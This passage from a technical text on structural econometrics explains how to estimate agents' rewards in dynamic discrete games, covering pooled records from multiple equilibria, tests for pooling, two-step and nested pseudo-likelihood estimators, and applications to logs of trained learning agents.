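The analyst can't detect the pooling from these frequencies. Agent 2's equation also gives θ = −1, so the two agents' estimates agree. Changing the mix doesn't help either. If a share w of the records comes from (1, 0), agent 1's equation is w = 1 + θ(1 − w), and its solution is −1 for any w below one. The pair (0.5, 0.5) is also an equilibrium of the game with θ = −1. Analysing the two sets of records separately would have correctly shown only that θ is −1 or lower, but pooling them gives a precise value that is wrong.

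The error matters for prediction. Suppose a machine on a fixed schedule replaced agent 2 and used the resource half the time. An agent with θ = −1 would also use it half the time, but the real agent 1 would never use it.

Some mixtures do produce a visible conflict between the two agents' equations. If half the records come from (1/3, 1/3) and half from (1, 0), the pooled frequencies are 2/3 and 1/6. Agent 1's equation then gives the correct value, −2, but agent 2's gives −1.25.

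Pooling records from different equilibria fails because best responses are not linear. In this game the response has a kink where it reaches zero, so the average of two best responses need not be a best response to the average of the opponents' strategies. *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information* (De Paula and Tang, 2012) studies one-shot games in which the log may mix several equilibria. The mixed frequencies generally don't satisfy the best-response equations, even though each equilibrium does, and more data of the same kind only makes the analyst more confident in the wrong θ.

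### The trace in the joint actions

The agents' joint actions in the pooled log do suggest that the records come from more than one equilibrium. Private shocks are independent across agents, so within one equilibrium and one state the agents' actions are independent too. An analyst who believed the frequencies (0.5, 0.5) would therefore expect both agents to use the resource in a quarter of periods and neither to use it in another quarter. Neither event happens in the pooled log, where the two agents' actions are perfectly negatively correlated.

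De Paula and Tang turn this into a test. Let Dᵢ be 1 if agent i takes the action in question and 0 otherwise, and for each state x compute

Δᵢ(x) = E[Dᵢ Σ Dⱼ | x] − E[Dᵢ | x] · E[Σ Dⱼ | x],

where the sums run over the other agents. If shocks are independent, the log mixes several equilibria in state x exactly when Δᵢ(x) differs from zero for at least one agent. In the example Δ is 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 for both.

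When a log mixes equilibria, the sign of Δᵢ indicates whether the other agents' actions help or hurt agent i. If θ is negative, agent 1 uses the resource less in equilibria where agent 2 uses it more, so the mixture produces a negative correlation. If agents gain from acting together, the correlation is positive. The analyst doesn't need to assume a formula for the payoffs or a distribution for the shocks. De Paula and Tang applied the method to the timing of commercial breaks on US radio. Their results support Andrew Sweeting's earlier finding that stations have stronger incentives to air commercials simultaneously during rush hours and in smaller markets.

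With three or more agents, some may behave identically in every equilibrium. In one of de Paula and Tang's examples, agent 1 acts with probability 0.06 in both equilibria, while agents 2 and 3 swap probabilities of 0.78 and 0.01. Agent 1 faces the same expected number of active rivals in both, so the analyst can still estimate its reward from pooled data. De Paula and Tang therefore test each agent separately and correct for running several tests. In simulations of this game, the procedure mostly reached no conclusion about agent 1 and found the negative effect for the other two.

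### A shared hidden state leaves the same trace

Correlated actions do not prove that the log mixes equilibria. Suppose the two agents are fishermen who work opposite sides of a bay and don't affect each other, so θ = 0. Each morning the current favours one side, and fishing on the other carries an extra cost of 1. Both fishermen see the current, but the log does not record it. The favoured fisherman always goes out and the other never does. If each side is favoured half the time, the log has the same frequencies and the same perfect negative correlation as the pooled log, although there is only one equilibrium and no interaction. Aguirregabiria and colleagues therefore treat multiple equilibria in the data and hidden variables correlated across players as two separate identification problems.

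The two explanations differ in timing, because the current changes from day to day, whereas an equilibrium is assumed to stay the same throughout a group's records. De Paula and Tang use this difference by matching, within each group, agent 1's action in one period with agent 2's action in another period that has the same observed state. If currents are independent from day to day, this removes the correlation caused by fishermen sharing a current, but the correlation that comes from pooling groups that play (1, 0) with groups that play (0, 1) remains.

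Re-pairing cannot remove a permanent hidden difference. If the current always favours agent 1 in some bays and agent 2 in others, the re-paired actions are still correlated, just as they would be under two equilibria.

The hidden variable may also have no effect on payoffs. For example, two agents could take turns by following a signal that works like a traffic light. An analyst who cannot rule this out has to accept weaker conclusions. *Estimating Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (2022) introduces Markov correlated equilibrium, which covers everything that could happen if the players see more signals than the analyst assumes. Under this concept, the data usually narrow the parameters only to a set of values. In the shared-resource game, the analyst could conclude from a log of perfect turn-taking only that θ is −1 or lower.

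### Testing whether groups can share one estimate

*Pooling data across markets in dynamic Markov games* (Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi, 2016) compares groups directly. Its tests need repeated observations of each group but allow the agents' shocks to be correlated within a period.

The first test asks whether each group's choice probabilities match the pooled ones. Its statistic is

T = Σ nⱼ(x) [P̂ⱼ(a | x) − P̂(a | x)]² / P̂(a | x),

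summed over groups j, states x and joint actions a. Here nⱼ(x) is the number of times group j visited state x, P̂ⱼ is the group's own frequency and P̂ is the pooled one. For two groups of ten periods each, one playing (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), T is 20. The usual 5% critical value for four possible joint actions is 7.8, so the test rejects pooling. The same formula works for the probabilities of moving between states.

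A second test compares how much time each group spends in each state. It compares far fewer numbers, so it is more sensitive in small samples, but it can miss a difference because two policies may lead to the same long-run shares. Otsu and colleagues recommend starting with this second test and, if it finds no difference, running the first. A third test suits data with many groups and few periods. It takes groups that started in the same state and checks whether the pooled transition probabilities correctly predict where they went next.

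Otsu and colleagues tried the tests on data simulated from two of the three equilibria of a market-entry game with two firms. The table gives the percentage of the 1,000 data sets in which each test detected the mixture at the 5% level.

| Groups | Periods per group | Split between equilibria | Time in each state | Choice probabilities | Prediction from starting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 50/50 | 89.0 | 44.6 | 36.5 |
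| 40 | 20 | 90/10 | 45.5 | 16.0 | 26.0 |
| 40 | 80 | 90/10 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 58.8 |
| 640 | 5 | 50/50 | 78.0 | 1.5 | 69.3 |

With 40 groups and 20 periods, even the best test fails more than half the time to detect that a tenth of the groups play a different equilibrium. Very short records can also cause false alarms. With 20 groups observed for five periods each, the choice-probability test rejected pooling in about 13% of data sets that contained only one equilibrium.

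They then tested an assumption made in a published study. Stephen Ryan had estimated a dynamic game of the US Portland cement industry from 23 regional markets observed between 1980 and 1998. He assumed that all markets played one equilibrium before the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act and another afterwards. Otsu and colleagues summarised each market by its total capacity. For the years up to 1990, the test on transition probabilities rejected a common process (p = 0.009), but the test on time spent in each state did not (p = 0.33). For the later years, the evidence against a common process was weaker, with p-values of 0.089 and 0.60 respectively.

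Part of the difference came from market size. After splitting the markets by population, Otsu and colleagues no longer rejected pooling at the 5% level for small and medium markets, but they still rejected it for large markets before 1990, even after allowing for two hidden types of market. They call the results suggestive because the sample is small, and they warn that repeating a test on subsamples until it stops rejecting is not statistically justified. A rejection could also come from several equilibria, different rules or payoffs, or a permanent hidden difference between markets, and the test does not distinguish between these causes.

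The choice of state variable matters too. Replacing each firm's capacity with the market total keeps the test manageable but discards the firms' identities. In the shared-resource game, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have one agent using the resource, so a test based on the number of users could not tell them apart.

### Separate estimates and hidden labels

When the groups are known, the simplest remedy is to estimate choice probabilities separately for each group and use the same θ for all of them. Each group's record must then be long enough to cover the states that matter. Aguirregabiria and Mira add that analysts who smooth their frequency estimates, using information from similar observations, must not smooth across groups that may be playing different equilibria.

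Keeping the groups separate can also yield more information about the rewards than a single equilibrium would, because a second equilibrium acts like a change of opponent. When the reward for using the resource alone is u + α, the symmetric log gives only α + θ/3 = −2/3, which is also consistent with no interaction. If a second group plays (1, 0) under the same rewards, agent 1 always uses the resource, even with a draw close to zero, so α cannot be negative. The first equation then implies that θ is at most −2, which rules out the explanation without interaction.

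If the analyst doesn't know which groups belong together, a finite mixture model can try to recover the missing labels. Each group gets a hidden label l, which occurs with probability w_l and has its own choice probabilities. The probability of a group's actions is then

Σ w_l ∏ Pᵢˡ(aᵢₜ | xₜ),

with the sum over labels and the product over agents and periods. A common way to fit the model, the expectation-maximisation algorithm, starts from a guess, computes how likely each label is for each group, re-estimates the choice probabilities with those likelihoods as weights, and repeats. Otsu and colleagues point to methods of this kind by Arcidiacono and Miller and by Kasahara and Shimotsu. The label probabilities may have to depend on the state in which a record begins, because the equilibrium a group plays helps determine which states it reaches.

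The data must contain enough independent evidence about each label. With two agents, two actions, two labels and a single period, the log gives three free frequencies, but the model has five unknowns: one label probability and four choice probabilities. A third agent brings both counts to seven. The analyst can then solve for everything except which label is which, if every agent behaves differently under the two labels. De Paula and Tang's three-agent example fails this condition because agent 1 behaves the same under both. More periods can replace extra agents, since a group keeps its label from one period to the next.

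The analyst also has to choose the number of labels, and checking that choice takes a lot of data. Otsu and colleagues simulated 500 groups, half of which followed a third pattern that a two-label model leaves out. Their better test detected the problem 9% of the time with ten periods per group, 80% with 30, and almost always with 50. A version of the nested pseudo-likelihood algorithm estimates hidden market types along with the rewards.

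A recovered label may stand for an equilibrium or for a hidden difference in payoffs. One way to check is to look for a single θ that fits every label. Suppose the mixture model finds the patterns (1/3, 1/3) and (0.2, 0.4), the frequencies from ordinary days and from days when agent 2 alone pays a fee. No single θ fits agent 2's behaviour in both, so two equilibria of the same game cannot explain the data. When one θ does fit, several equilibria can explain the data, but other explanations are still possible.

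### How common are multiple equilibria?

This effort is unnecessary if the game has only one equilibrium. Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, searched for equilibria in a model of two otherwise identical firms that enter and leave a market. The firms can act only at random times, so they never move simultaneously. Blevins and Jeong drew 100 million combinations of profits, entry costs, exit values, discount rates and decision rates, and ran a numerical solver from at least 5,000 starting points for each.

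More than one equilibrium appeared in 3.31% of cases. The share rose to 16% when a market could support one firm but not two, the discount rate was at most 5%, and decisions were not too rare.

- **Competition.** When two firms cannot both make a profit, each wants to stay only if it expects the other to leave, and either firm can be the one that stays.
- **Commitment.** High entry costs and low exit values make a firm's presence hard to reverse. Its rival then has to take that presence as given. Patient firms also have multiple equilibria more often.
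- **Decision frequency.** If firms rarely act, they hardly interact. If they act very often, neither can commit to anything. Multiple equilibria are most common in between.

Of the cases with several equilibria, 99.49% had exactly three. One was symmetric and unstable, meaning that small deviations from it grow when the solver repeatedly updates the firms' values. The other two were stable and differed only in which firm played which role, like (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the shared-resource game. Switching from one stable equilibrium to the other left total profits and the long-run number of active firms unchanged, but in the median case it changed the share of time that firm 1 was active by 81 percentage points.

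The 3.31% applies to the ranges that Blevins and Jeong chose to sample, and real games are not spread evenly over them. The percentage could also be very different for another type of game. Blevins notes that removing simultaneous moves eliminates one source of multiple equilibria, and that letting agents act at different rates reduces symmetry, which is another source. Both sources remain when identical agents move at the same moment.

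Sometimes an analyst can prove that the equilibrium is unique. Blevins and Jeong cite a condition for this in one-shot games with two agents and two actions. The size of the interaction effect times the highest value of the shock's density must be below one. In the shared-resource game that highest value is 1, so the equilibrium is unique whenever θ lies between −1 and 0. But checking the condition with an estimate from pooled data can be circular. A mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives an estimate of θ = −1, at the edge of that range, because pooling has already hidden how strongly the agents interact.

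### Training runs as groups

Agents that learn together can settle on different equilibria just because they started from different points. Suppose two copies of a learning program play the shared-resource game with θ = −2 and take turns switching to their best response. If agent 2 starts by using the resource 30% of the time, agent 1 responds with 40%, agent 2 drops to 20%, agent 1 rises to 60%, agent 2 stops using it, and agent 1 then uses it all the time. If agent 2 starts at 40%, the same process ends with agent 2 using the resource all the time and agent 1 never using it. A neural network's starting point depends on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random choices in training. Two runs with the same code and rewards but different seeds could therefore reach opposite equilibria.

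Real training algorithms adjust policies more gradually and with more noise, so this calculation shows only that seeds can matter. Whether they do in a particular system has to be checked from its training runs. The safe default is to treat each run as a separate group, so the log must identify the run and which network filled each role. Agents that keep memories between episodes may also form conventions after training, in which case each deployment needs its own group.

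An analyst with access to the trained agents can check this much more easily than an economist with 19 years of cement data, because the analyst can freeze the policies and run more episodes until each group's record is long enough. If the analyst can also read the networks' action probabilities, they can compare runs state by state without a statistical test. Differences between runs may not mean different equilibria, though, because training may have stopped before the agents reached one.

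Software also introduces shared hidden variables. Two agents may receive the same unlogged instruction or sensor reading, or draw their random actions from the same random number generator. Their actions can then be correlated even within a single run. Recording all inputs and giving each agent an independent source of randomness removes these causes.

Pairing agents from different runs can also produce a record that no equilibrium describes. If agent 1 comes from a run that settled on (1, 0) and agent 2 from one that settled on (0, 1), both always use the resource and each loses 1.5 per period on average. Neither responds optimally to its new partner, so grouping the data differently won't help. The same can happen when separately trained agents first meet in deployment. If they adapt to each other, their policies change during the recording, which also breaks the assumption that the records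 come from one equilibrium.

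## The two-step estimate: policies first, rewards second

If the records plausibly come from one equilibrium and the reward formula has few enough parameters for the data to identify them, an analyst can estimate θ without solving the game. The analyst first estimates how the agents behave, then finds the θ that comes closest to making this behaviour each agent's best response.

### The procedure

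The calculation is simplest when the reward is linear in θ, so that Πᵢ(a, x) = zᵢ(a, x)·θ. Here zᵢ(a, x) is a list of K features that the analyst can compute from the state and the joint action. For an open supermarket, the first feature is S/(2 + n)², the second is −1, and the third is −1 if the store was closed last period and 0 otherwise. The matching entries of θ are θ_R, the fixed cost and the entry cost. A closed store's features are all zero. The formulas below use Gumbel shocks with mean zero and scale one.

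The analyst first estimates the choice and transition probabilities. With few states and many records, simple counts are enough. P̂ᵢ(a | x) is the share of visits to state x in which agent i took action a, and f̂ is the share of times that a joint action in a given state led to each next state. In larger state spaces, the analyst can use a kernel smoother or a flexible logit, which also use data from similar states.

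Averaging zᵢ over the other agents' actions, with P̂ as weights, gives zᵢᴾ(aᵢ, x), the expected features this period when agent i takes action aᵢ in state x. Averaging f̂ with the same weights gives fᵢᴾ(x′ | x, aᵢ), the probability of moving from x to x′ when agent i takes aᵢ. Averaging fᵢᴾ over agent i's own actions as well gives F, the matrix of transition probabilities when every agent follows P̂.

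The next task is to value the future. Let Vᵢ list agent i's value in every state if everyone, including agent i, follows P̂. It solves

(I − βF) Vᵢ = Σ P̂ᵢ(a) ∗ [zᵢᴾ(a)·θ + eᵢ(a)], summed over agent i's actions a,

where I is the identity matrix and ∗ multiplies state by state. The right-hand side is agent i's expected payoff this period. Moving βFVᵢ across gives the familiar rule that today's value is today's payoff plus the discounted value of tomorrow's state.

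The term eᵢ(a, x) is the average shock for action a when the agent chooses it. With Gumbel shocks it equals −log P̂ᵢ(a | x). An agent takes a rare action when the shock is unusually favourable, so the average shock is 2.30 for an action taken a tenth of the time, compared with 0.69 for one taken half the time.

Because θ enters linearly, the analyst can solve the system before knowing θ. Write Vᵢ = Wᵢθ + wᵢ, where

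(I − βF) Wᵢ = Σ P̂ᵢ(a) ∗ zᵢᴾ(a) and (I − βF) wᵢ = Σ P̂ᵢ(a) ∗ eᵢ(a).

Wᵢ contains agent i's expected discounted total of each feature from each starting state, and wᵢ contains the expected discounted total of its shocks. Rawat and Rust count K + 1 linear systems for a single agent. A game needs K + 1 for each agent, but all the systems share the matrix I − βF, and the analyst solves each one only once.

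These totals give the regressors for each action:

Zᵢ(a, x) = zᵢᴾ(a, x) + β Σ fᵢᴾ(x′ | x, a) Wᵢ(x′),

Eᵢ(a, x) = β Σ fᵢᴾ(x′ | x, a) wᵢ(x′),

summed over next states x′. Zᵢ is the present and future features that follow from taking action a now, and Eᵢ is the future shocks. The best response is then

Ψᵢ(a | x; θ, P̂) = exp(Zᵢ(a, x)θ + Eᵢ(a, x)) / Σ exp(Zᵢ(b, x)θ + Eᵢ(b, x)), summed over actions b.

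Finally, the analyst chooses the θ that maximises the pseudo-likelihood, Σ log Ψᵢ(aᵢₜ | xₜ; θ, P̂), over all agents and periods. This is a logit regression with the coefficient on Eᵢ fixed at one. With two actions and normal shocks it becomes a probit, the case Aguirregabiria and Mira work out. In both cases the objective is concave in θ, so any local maximum a standard optimiser finds is also the global maximum.

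The fishing example shows what the regressors do. The agent fishes a full stock half the time and a low stock a tenth of the time, with a discount factor of 0.9. Let θ_F and θ_L be the rewards for fishing a full and a low stock, with waiting fixed at 0. Solving the linear systems shows that an agent starting with a full stock can expect a discounted total of 3.35 full-stock catches, against 2.98 when it starts with a low one. Fishing now therefore costs 0.9 × 0.37 = 0.33 of a later full-stock catch. The log-odds of fishing a full stock are

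0.67θ_F + 0.07θ_L − 0.24,

where 0.67 is the catch now minus the 0.33 given up later. For a low stock they are −0.33θ_F + 1.07θ_L − 0.24. Setting these equal to the observed log-odds of 0 and −2.20 gives θ_F = 0.53 and θ_L = −1.67, the values found earlier by working backwards from the policy.

### Why multiple equilibria do not get in the way

The analyst fixes P̂ before searching over θ, so each θ has exactly one pseudo-likelihood, however many equilibria it supports. P̂ estimates the equilibrium the agents selected, so the analyst doesn't need to find the others or explain why the agents didn't play them.

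Suppose that in 100 logged periods of the shared-resource game, agent 1 uses the resource 34 times and agent 2 uses it 32 times. There are no future payoffs to value, so the only regressor is the other agent's frequency of use. Agent 1's best response is to use the resource with probability 1 + 0.32θ, and agent 2's is to use it with probability 1 + 0.34θ. Matching agent 1's frequency would require θ = −2.06, and matching agent 2's would require θ = −2.00. The pseudo-likelihood is highest at θ ≈ −2.03.

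The analyst gets close to the true value of −2 without an equilibrium solver. The observed frequencies don't have to be an exact equilibrium, and here they aren't, since the best responses to them with θ = −2.03 are 0.35 and 0.31.

### Other ways to fit the second step

Pseudo-likelihood is a sensible default when actions are discrete and the first step is precise, but the logarithm makes it sensitive to mistakes about rare events. If an error in P̂ lowers the predicted probability of an action from 0.05 to 0.001, each occurrence of that action lowers the log pseudo-likelihood by 6.9 instead of 3.0, so a few such observations can change the estimate of θ substantially.

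Pakes, Ostrovsky and Berry (2007), in *Simple Estimators for the Parameters of Discrete Dynamic Games*, use moment conditions instead. The analyst chooses θ so that predicted and observed behaviour agree on average, for example in the overall rates of entry and exit:

Σ [1{aᵢₜ = a} − Ψᵢ(a | xₜ; θ, P̂)] h(xₜ) = 0,

where 1{aᵢₜ = a} is one if agent i took action a and zero otherwise, and h is a function of the state chosen by the analyst. Errors in individual states can then partly cancel. With h = 1 and both agents combined, the shared-resource log gives 0.66 = 2 + 0.66θ, so θ is again −2.03. Simple averages of this kind suit short logs with a noisy first step. With a long log they waste information about how behaviour varies between states.

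Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler's asymptotic least squares minimises the gap between observed and best-response probabilities,

[P̂ − Ψ(θ, P̂)]′ A [P̂ − Ψ(θ, P̂)],

where the matrix A sets the weight of each gap. Aguirregabiria and Mira's pseudo-likelihood estimators belong to the same family, with particular choices of A. The most precise choice is the inverse of the variance of the gaps, which gives less weight to noisy ones and allows for the same error in P̂ appearing on both sides. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, cite a result by Bugni and Bunting that this version is more efficient than even an iterated pseudo-likelihood estimator. It is the best choice for a long log. In a short one, the analyst must estimate the weights from the same noisy data.

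When rewards are linear in θ, the analyst can avoid numerical optimisation by comparing log-odds instead of probabilities:

log [P̂ᵢ(a | x) / P̂ᵢ(b | x)] − [Eᵢ(a, x) − Eᵢ(b, x)] = [Zᵢ(a, x) − Zᵢ(b, x)] θ.

This is a linear regression with one observation for each agent, state and pair of actions. In the shared-resource game, the equivalent is to regress P̂₁ − 1 = −0.66 on P̂₂ = 0.32, and P̂₂ − 1 = −0.68 on P̂₁ = 0.34, in a single regression without a constant. The slope is −2.03.

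None of these methods works directly if agents make continuous choices, such as how much to invest. *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition* (Bajari, Benkard and Levin, 2007) uses forward simulation for this case. The analyst estimates each agent's policy, simulates many future paths under these policies, and adds up the discounted features. The analyst then changes one agent's policy, keeps the others' fixed, and simulates again. In equilibrium no such change can raise the agent's expected payoff, so each alternative policy gives an inequality that θ should satisfy. The estimate is the θ with the smallest total squared violation of these inequalities.

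The result depends on which alternatives the analyst tries. In the shared-resource log, agent 1 uses the resource when its draw exceeds 0.66. Comparing this rule with "never use" and "always use" shows only that θ lies between −2.59 and −1.03. Comparing it with rules that raise or lower the frequency of use by 5 percentage points narrows the range to between −2.14 and −1.98. Adusumilli and Eckardt warn that this approach may leave a range of parameters even when the model identifies a single value, and that simulating a limited number of paths adds bias. The approach's main advantage is that it can handle continuous actions.

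### How first-step errors reach the rewards

The second step treats P̂ as if it were the true P. Let M be the number of independent records, such as towns or training runs. If the analyst knew P, the variance of √M(θ̂ − θ) would approach Ω_θθ⁻¹, where Ω_θθ is the variance of the score, the derivative of one record's log pseudo-likelihood with respect to θ. When the analyst has to estimate P, Aguirregabiria and Mira give the variance as

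V = Ω_θθ⁻¹ + Ω_θθ⁻¹ Ω_θP Σ Ω_θP′ Ω_θθ⁻¹.

Σ is the variance of the first-step error, √M(P̂ − P), and Ω_θP measures how strongly that error affects the score. With a single agent, Ω_θP is zero because a small error in the agent's own future policy has no first-order effect on the value of behaving optimally. In a game, errors in the other agents' policies still affect the score because they change the agent's best response.

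The formula leaves out any correlation between the errors in the two steps. This is correct if the analyst estimates P from one set of records and θ from another of the same size. When both steps use the same log, the correlation can matter a lot. In the shared-resource game, each period is an independent record, so M is the number of periods. At the symmetric equilibrium, Ω_θθ is 1, both entries of Ω_θP are −3, and each agent's frequency has a variance of 2/9. The formula gives V = 1 + 4 = 5. With the same log in both steps, the correlation adds another 4, for a total of 9.

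A direct calculation confirms this. Near the symmetric equilibrium the estimate is approximately 1 − 2/(P̂₁ + P̂₂), which has a variance of 9/M. With 100 periods, the standard error would be 0.10 if P were known. The formula gives 0.22, but the actual standard error is 0.30. Full maximum likelihood has the same standard error in this symmetric game, but in general the two-step estimator is less precise than full maximum likelihood. A safe way to obtain standard errors is to resample whole records and repeat both steps each time.

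First-step errors also bias the estimate of θ, even when they average to zero, because P̂ enters the formulas non-linearly. If both agents' frequencies came out at 0.28, the estimate would be −2.57, and at 0.38 it would be −1.63. These two estimates average −2.10, but the frequency halfway between, 0.33, gives −2.03.

Rarely visited states make this worse. Adusumilli and Eckardt simulate an entry game with five firms and ten levels of market size, which has 2⁵ × 10 = 320 states. With 1,000 markets, each state appears on average about three times per period. If a firm takes some action with probability 0.1, there is a 73% chance that it won't take that action in any of three visits. The estimated probability is then zero and −log P̂ is infinite, so the analyst has to smooth the frequencies, which introduces further errors. An error in one state also spreads, through wᵢ and Wᵢ, to every state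 from which the agents might reach it.

Noise in P̂ also tends to make agents look less responsive to their rivals than they are, because agents respond to their rivals' true probabilities, while the analyst has only noisy estimates of them. Aguirregabiria and Mira find serious bias in simulations with only five agents, which is one reason to iterate the estimate.

### Temporal-difference learning instead of a matrix

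The matrix I − βF has a row for every state, so it becomes unmanageable in a large game and does not exist in this form when states are continuous. Policy evaluation in reinforcement learning has the same problem. A common solution is temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimated value at each step toward the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step.

Adusumilli and Eckardt apply this idea to the two-step estimator and cover games explicitly. They approximate the regressors directly as Zᵢ(aᵢ, x) ≈ φ(aᵢ, x)·ω, where φ is a list of basis functions, such as powers of market size and of the number of rivals. The weights are

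ω̂ = {mean of φ(φ − βφ′)ᵀ}⁻¹ {mean of φ zᵢ(a, x)},

where φ′ is the same list evaluated at the agent's next action and state, and the means run over the log. A similar formula gives Eᵢ. The matrix to invert has one row per basis function, which can be as few as 12 in their five-firm game.

The analyst no longer needs to estimate transition probabilities or sum over the other agents' possible actions. The logged features already reflect what the others did, so averaging over the log replaces both calculations. If φ has a separate entry for every action in every state, the answer is identical to the matrix solution based on observed frequencies.

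A second version replaces the formula with repeated predictions from any machine-learning method, such as a random forest. Each round predicts the current reward plus the discounted estimate from the previous round. With a discount factor of 0.95 and the suggested 20 rounds, the error bound still includes 38% of the error in the starting guess, so the accuracy of that guess matters.

In simulations of a single firm with 15,552 possible states, the total mean squared error over seven parameters was between 0.07 and 0.11, compared with 1.11 for an estimator that grouped the states into coarse cells. The results for games are more mixed. The table shows the average estimated effect of competition in the five-firm game, where the true value is 1.

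| Markets | Second-order polynomial | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 3,000 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Adusumilli and Eckardt conclude that the choice of basis functions has little effect. This holds for the entry cost, but with 1,000 markets the most flexible polynomial halves the estimate of the parameter for how the firms interact. Their cross-validation procedure, which picks the basis with the smallest temporal-difference error on held-out data, selects the second-order polynomial.

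They also derive a correction for first-step error, which adds λ(a, x)·δ to each observation's score. Here δ is the temporal-difference error, and λ measures how much a mistake at that point would move the estimate of θ. A mistake about one state also distorts the values of the states that lead to it, so they compute λ recursively, backwards in time. The analyst estimates these quantities on one half of the data, applies them to the other half, then swaps the halves. Small first-step errors then have no first-order effect on the estimate of θ, and the usual standard errors are valid even with continuous states.

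The correction has a version for games, but the five-firm simulations do not use it. In the single-firm simulations, the correction raised the total error from 0.090 to 0.105 with the formula and from 0.067 to 0.097 with random forests. There was little bias to remove, and splitting the data added noise. It is still unclear how much the correction would help in a game, where the uncorrected estimates are visibly biased.

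In recent work limited to a single agent, *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation*, Khwaja and Srivastava (2026) speed up forward simulation. The standard method uses each simulated path to update only the value of its starting point. They instead update every state and action along the path, using the latest estimate for the next step in place of the rest of the path. Their method was 6 to 14 times faster in a model with about 5.77 million states. They suggest that it may help indirectly with games.

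Van der Laan and colleagues correct for errors in machine-learning estimates of the policy and the transitions without assuming a formula for the reward. Their confidence intervals cover quantities such as the reward an agent would earn under a different policy. *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning of Structural Parameters with General Conditional Moments* (Argañaraz, 2025) takes a more general approach, automating the construction of such corrections for models defined by conditional moment restrictions. One such restriction is that observed choices match best responses on average in every state, so the method might extend to games, but no one has yet measured the bias it would remove there.

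### When the analyst can query the agents

If the analyst can read the action probabilities in any state directly from the agents' networks, Σ is zero and the frequencies of rare actions don't need smoothing.

Fitting θ by pseudo-likelihood then adds avoidable sampling error, because the logged actions are only random draws from probabilities that the analyst already knows. It is better to use the exact probabilities in the log-odds regression. In the shared-resource game, they give θ = −2 without error, whereas 100 logged periods would leave a standard error of 0.10 even with P known. If no θ fits all the states, the remaining gaps show where the policy departs from the model.

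The analyst still has to estimate the value of future play. With access to the environment, the analyst can start from a chosen state and action, let the agents continue playing, and add up the discounted features. At a discount factor of 0.95, stopping after 100 steps leaves out only 0.6% of the total weight. Averaging over more runs reduces the noise, so precision depends on computing time rather than the length of a historical log.

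However, a network receives little training in states that its own play rarely reaches, so its probabilities there may be far from a best response, and querying those states may be uninformative. The analyst should give most weight to states that were common in training and check whether the rarer ones imply a similar θ. If the network has a memory, its probabilities also depend on earlier observations, so the analyst must supply a realistic history along with the current state.

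## Iterating the estimate: nested pseudo-likelihood

In a two-step estimate, the best responses under the estimated rewards do not quite match the frequencies used to estimate those rewards, and the two can differ greatly in a game with many rarely observed states. The best responses draw on the reward model and on data from every state, so they may well be better estimates of P than the raw frequencies. Aguirregabiria and Mira therefore feed them back into the first step and repeat.

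### The algorithm

The nested pseudo-likelihood (NPL) algorithm begins with a guess P̂₀, such as the observed frequencies, and sets k = 1.

1. Hold the choice probabilities at P̂ₖ₋₁ and find the rewards that best explain the log: θ̂ₖ = the θ that maximises Σ log Ψᵢ(aᵢₜ | xₜ; θ, P̂ₖ₋₁), summed over agents and periods.
2. Update the choice probabilities by one best response: P̂ₖ = Ψ(θ̂ₖ, P̂ₖ₋₁).
3. Stop if P̂ₖ and P̂ₖ₋₁ differ by less than a small tolerance. Otherwise raise k by one and return to step 1.

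The first pass through step 1 gives the two-step estimate. Step 2 computes a single best response instead of solving for an equilibrium at θ̂ₖ. NPL updates behaviour in the outer loop and searches over θ in the inner loop, which reverses the order in Rust's nested fixed point algorithm.

Suppose the true θ in the shared-resource game is −0.5, so the agents interact only weakly and the single equilibrium has both using the resource two thirds of the time. In a log of 100 periods, agent 1 uses it 70 times and agent 2 uses it 62 times. The first iteration gives θ = −0.516 and best responses of 0.680 and 0.639. The second leaves θ almost unchanged and moves the probabilities to 0.670 and 0.649. The gap between the agents roughly halves each time, and the iterations converge to θ = −0.515 with both probabilities at 0.66. The agents have the same reward function and this game has no lopsided equilibrium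 at such a θ, so the algorithm treats the difference between 70 and 62 as noise.

When rewards are linear in θ, an iteration takes about as much computation as one two-step estimate, because the analyst solves the linear systems for the regressors only once, at the new probabilities. With full maximum likelihood, the analyst has to solve such systems again for every trial value of P.

The same idea works with asymptotic least squares in the second step, but it takes longer to compute. In *Efficient and Convergent Sequential Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, Dearing and Blevins (2019) calculate from Bugni and Bunting's timings that the optimally weighted version takes 12 to 26 times as long per iteration in a game with only two agents and four states.

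### The algorithm is not the estimator

An NPL fixed point is a pair (θ, P) that the algorithm leaves unchanged. This means that θ maximises the pseudo-likelihood given P, and that P = Ψ(θ, P), so P is an equilibrium of the game with rewards θ. If every P has a single best-fitting θ, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one NPL fixed point for any log, but there may be several.

The NPL estimator is defined as the fixed point with the highest pseudo-likelihood. The iterative algorithm is one way to search for it, but it can stop at a fixed point with a lower pseudo-likelihood or fail to converge. Aguirregabiria and Marcoux (2021), in *Imposing equilibrium restrictions in the estimation of dynamic discrete games*, stress that failure to converge is not evidence that the fixed point does not exist. Aguirregabiria and Mira advise starting the algorithm from several different guesses and, if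 the limits differ, keeping the one with the highest pseudo-likelihood.

The NPL estimator also differs from maximum likelihood, although both return an equilibrium. Maximum likelihood lets the equilibrium shift with θ and selects the combination of the two that fits best. An NPL fixed point only requires that no other θ would fit better with P held fixed. With a single agent the two estimators are the same, but in games NPL is generally less precise. An analyst can recover the lost precision by taking one Newton step on the full likelihood, starting from the NPL estimate. Aguirregabiria and Mira show that the result is asymptotically efficient.

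### Consistency and its conditions

Aguirregabiria and Mira prove that, under the conditions below, the NPL estimator converges to the true θ as the number of markets grows, with approximately normal errors.

- The log comes from one equilibrium, or from one in each group that the analyst can identify. Markets are independent of one another, and every state has a positive probability of appearing.
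- No other θ has an equilibrium with the same choice probabilities.
- Best responses vary smoothly with θ and P, and the true θ lies inside the bounded range that the analyst searches.
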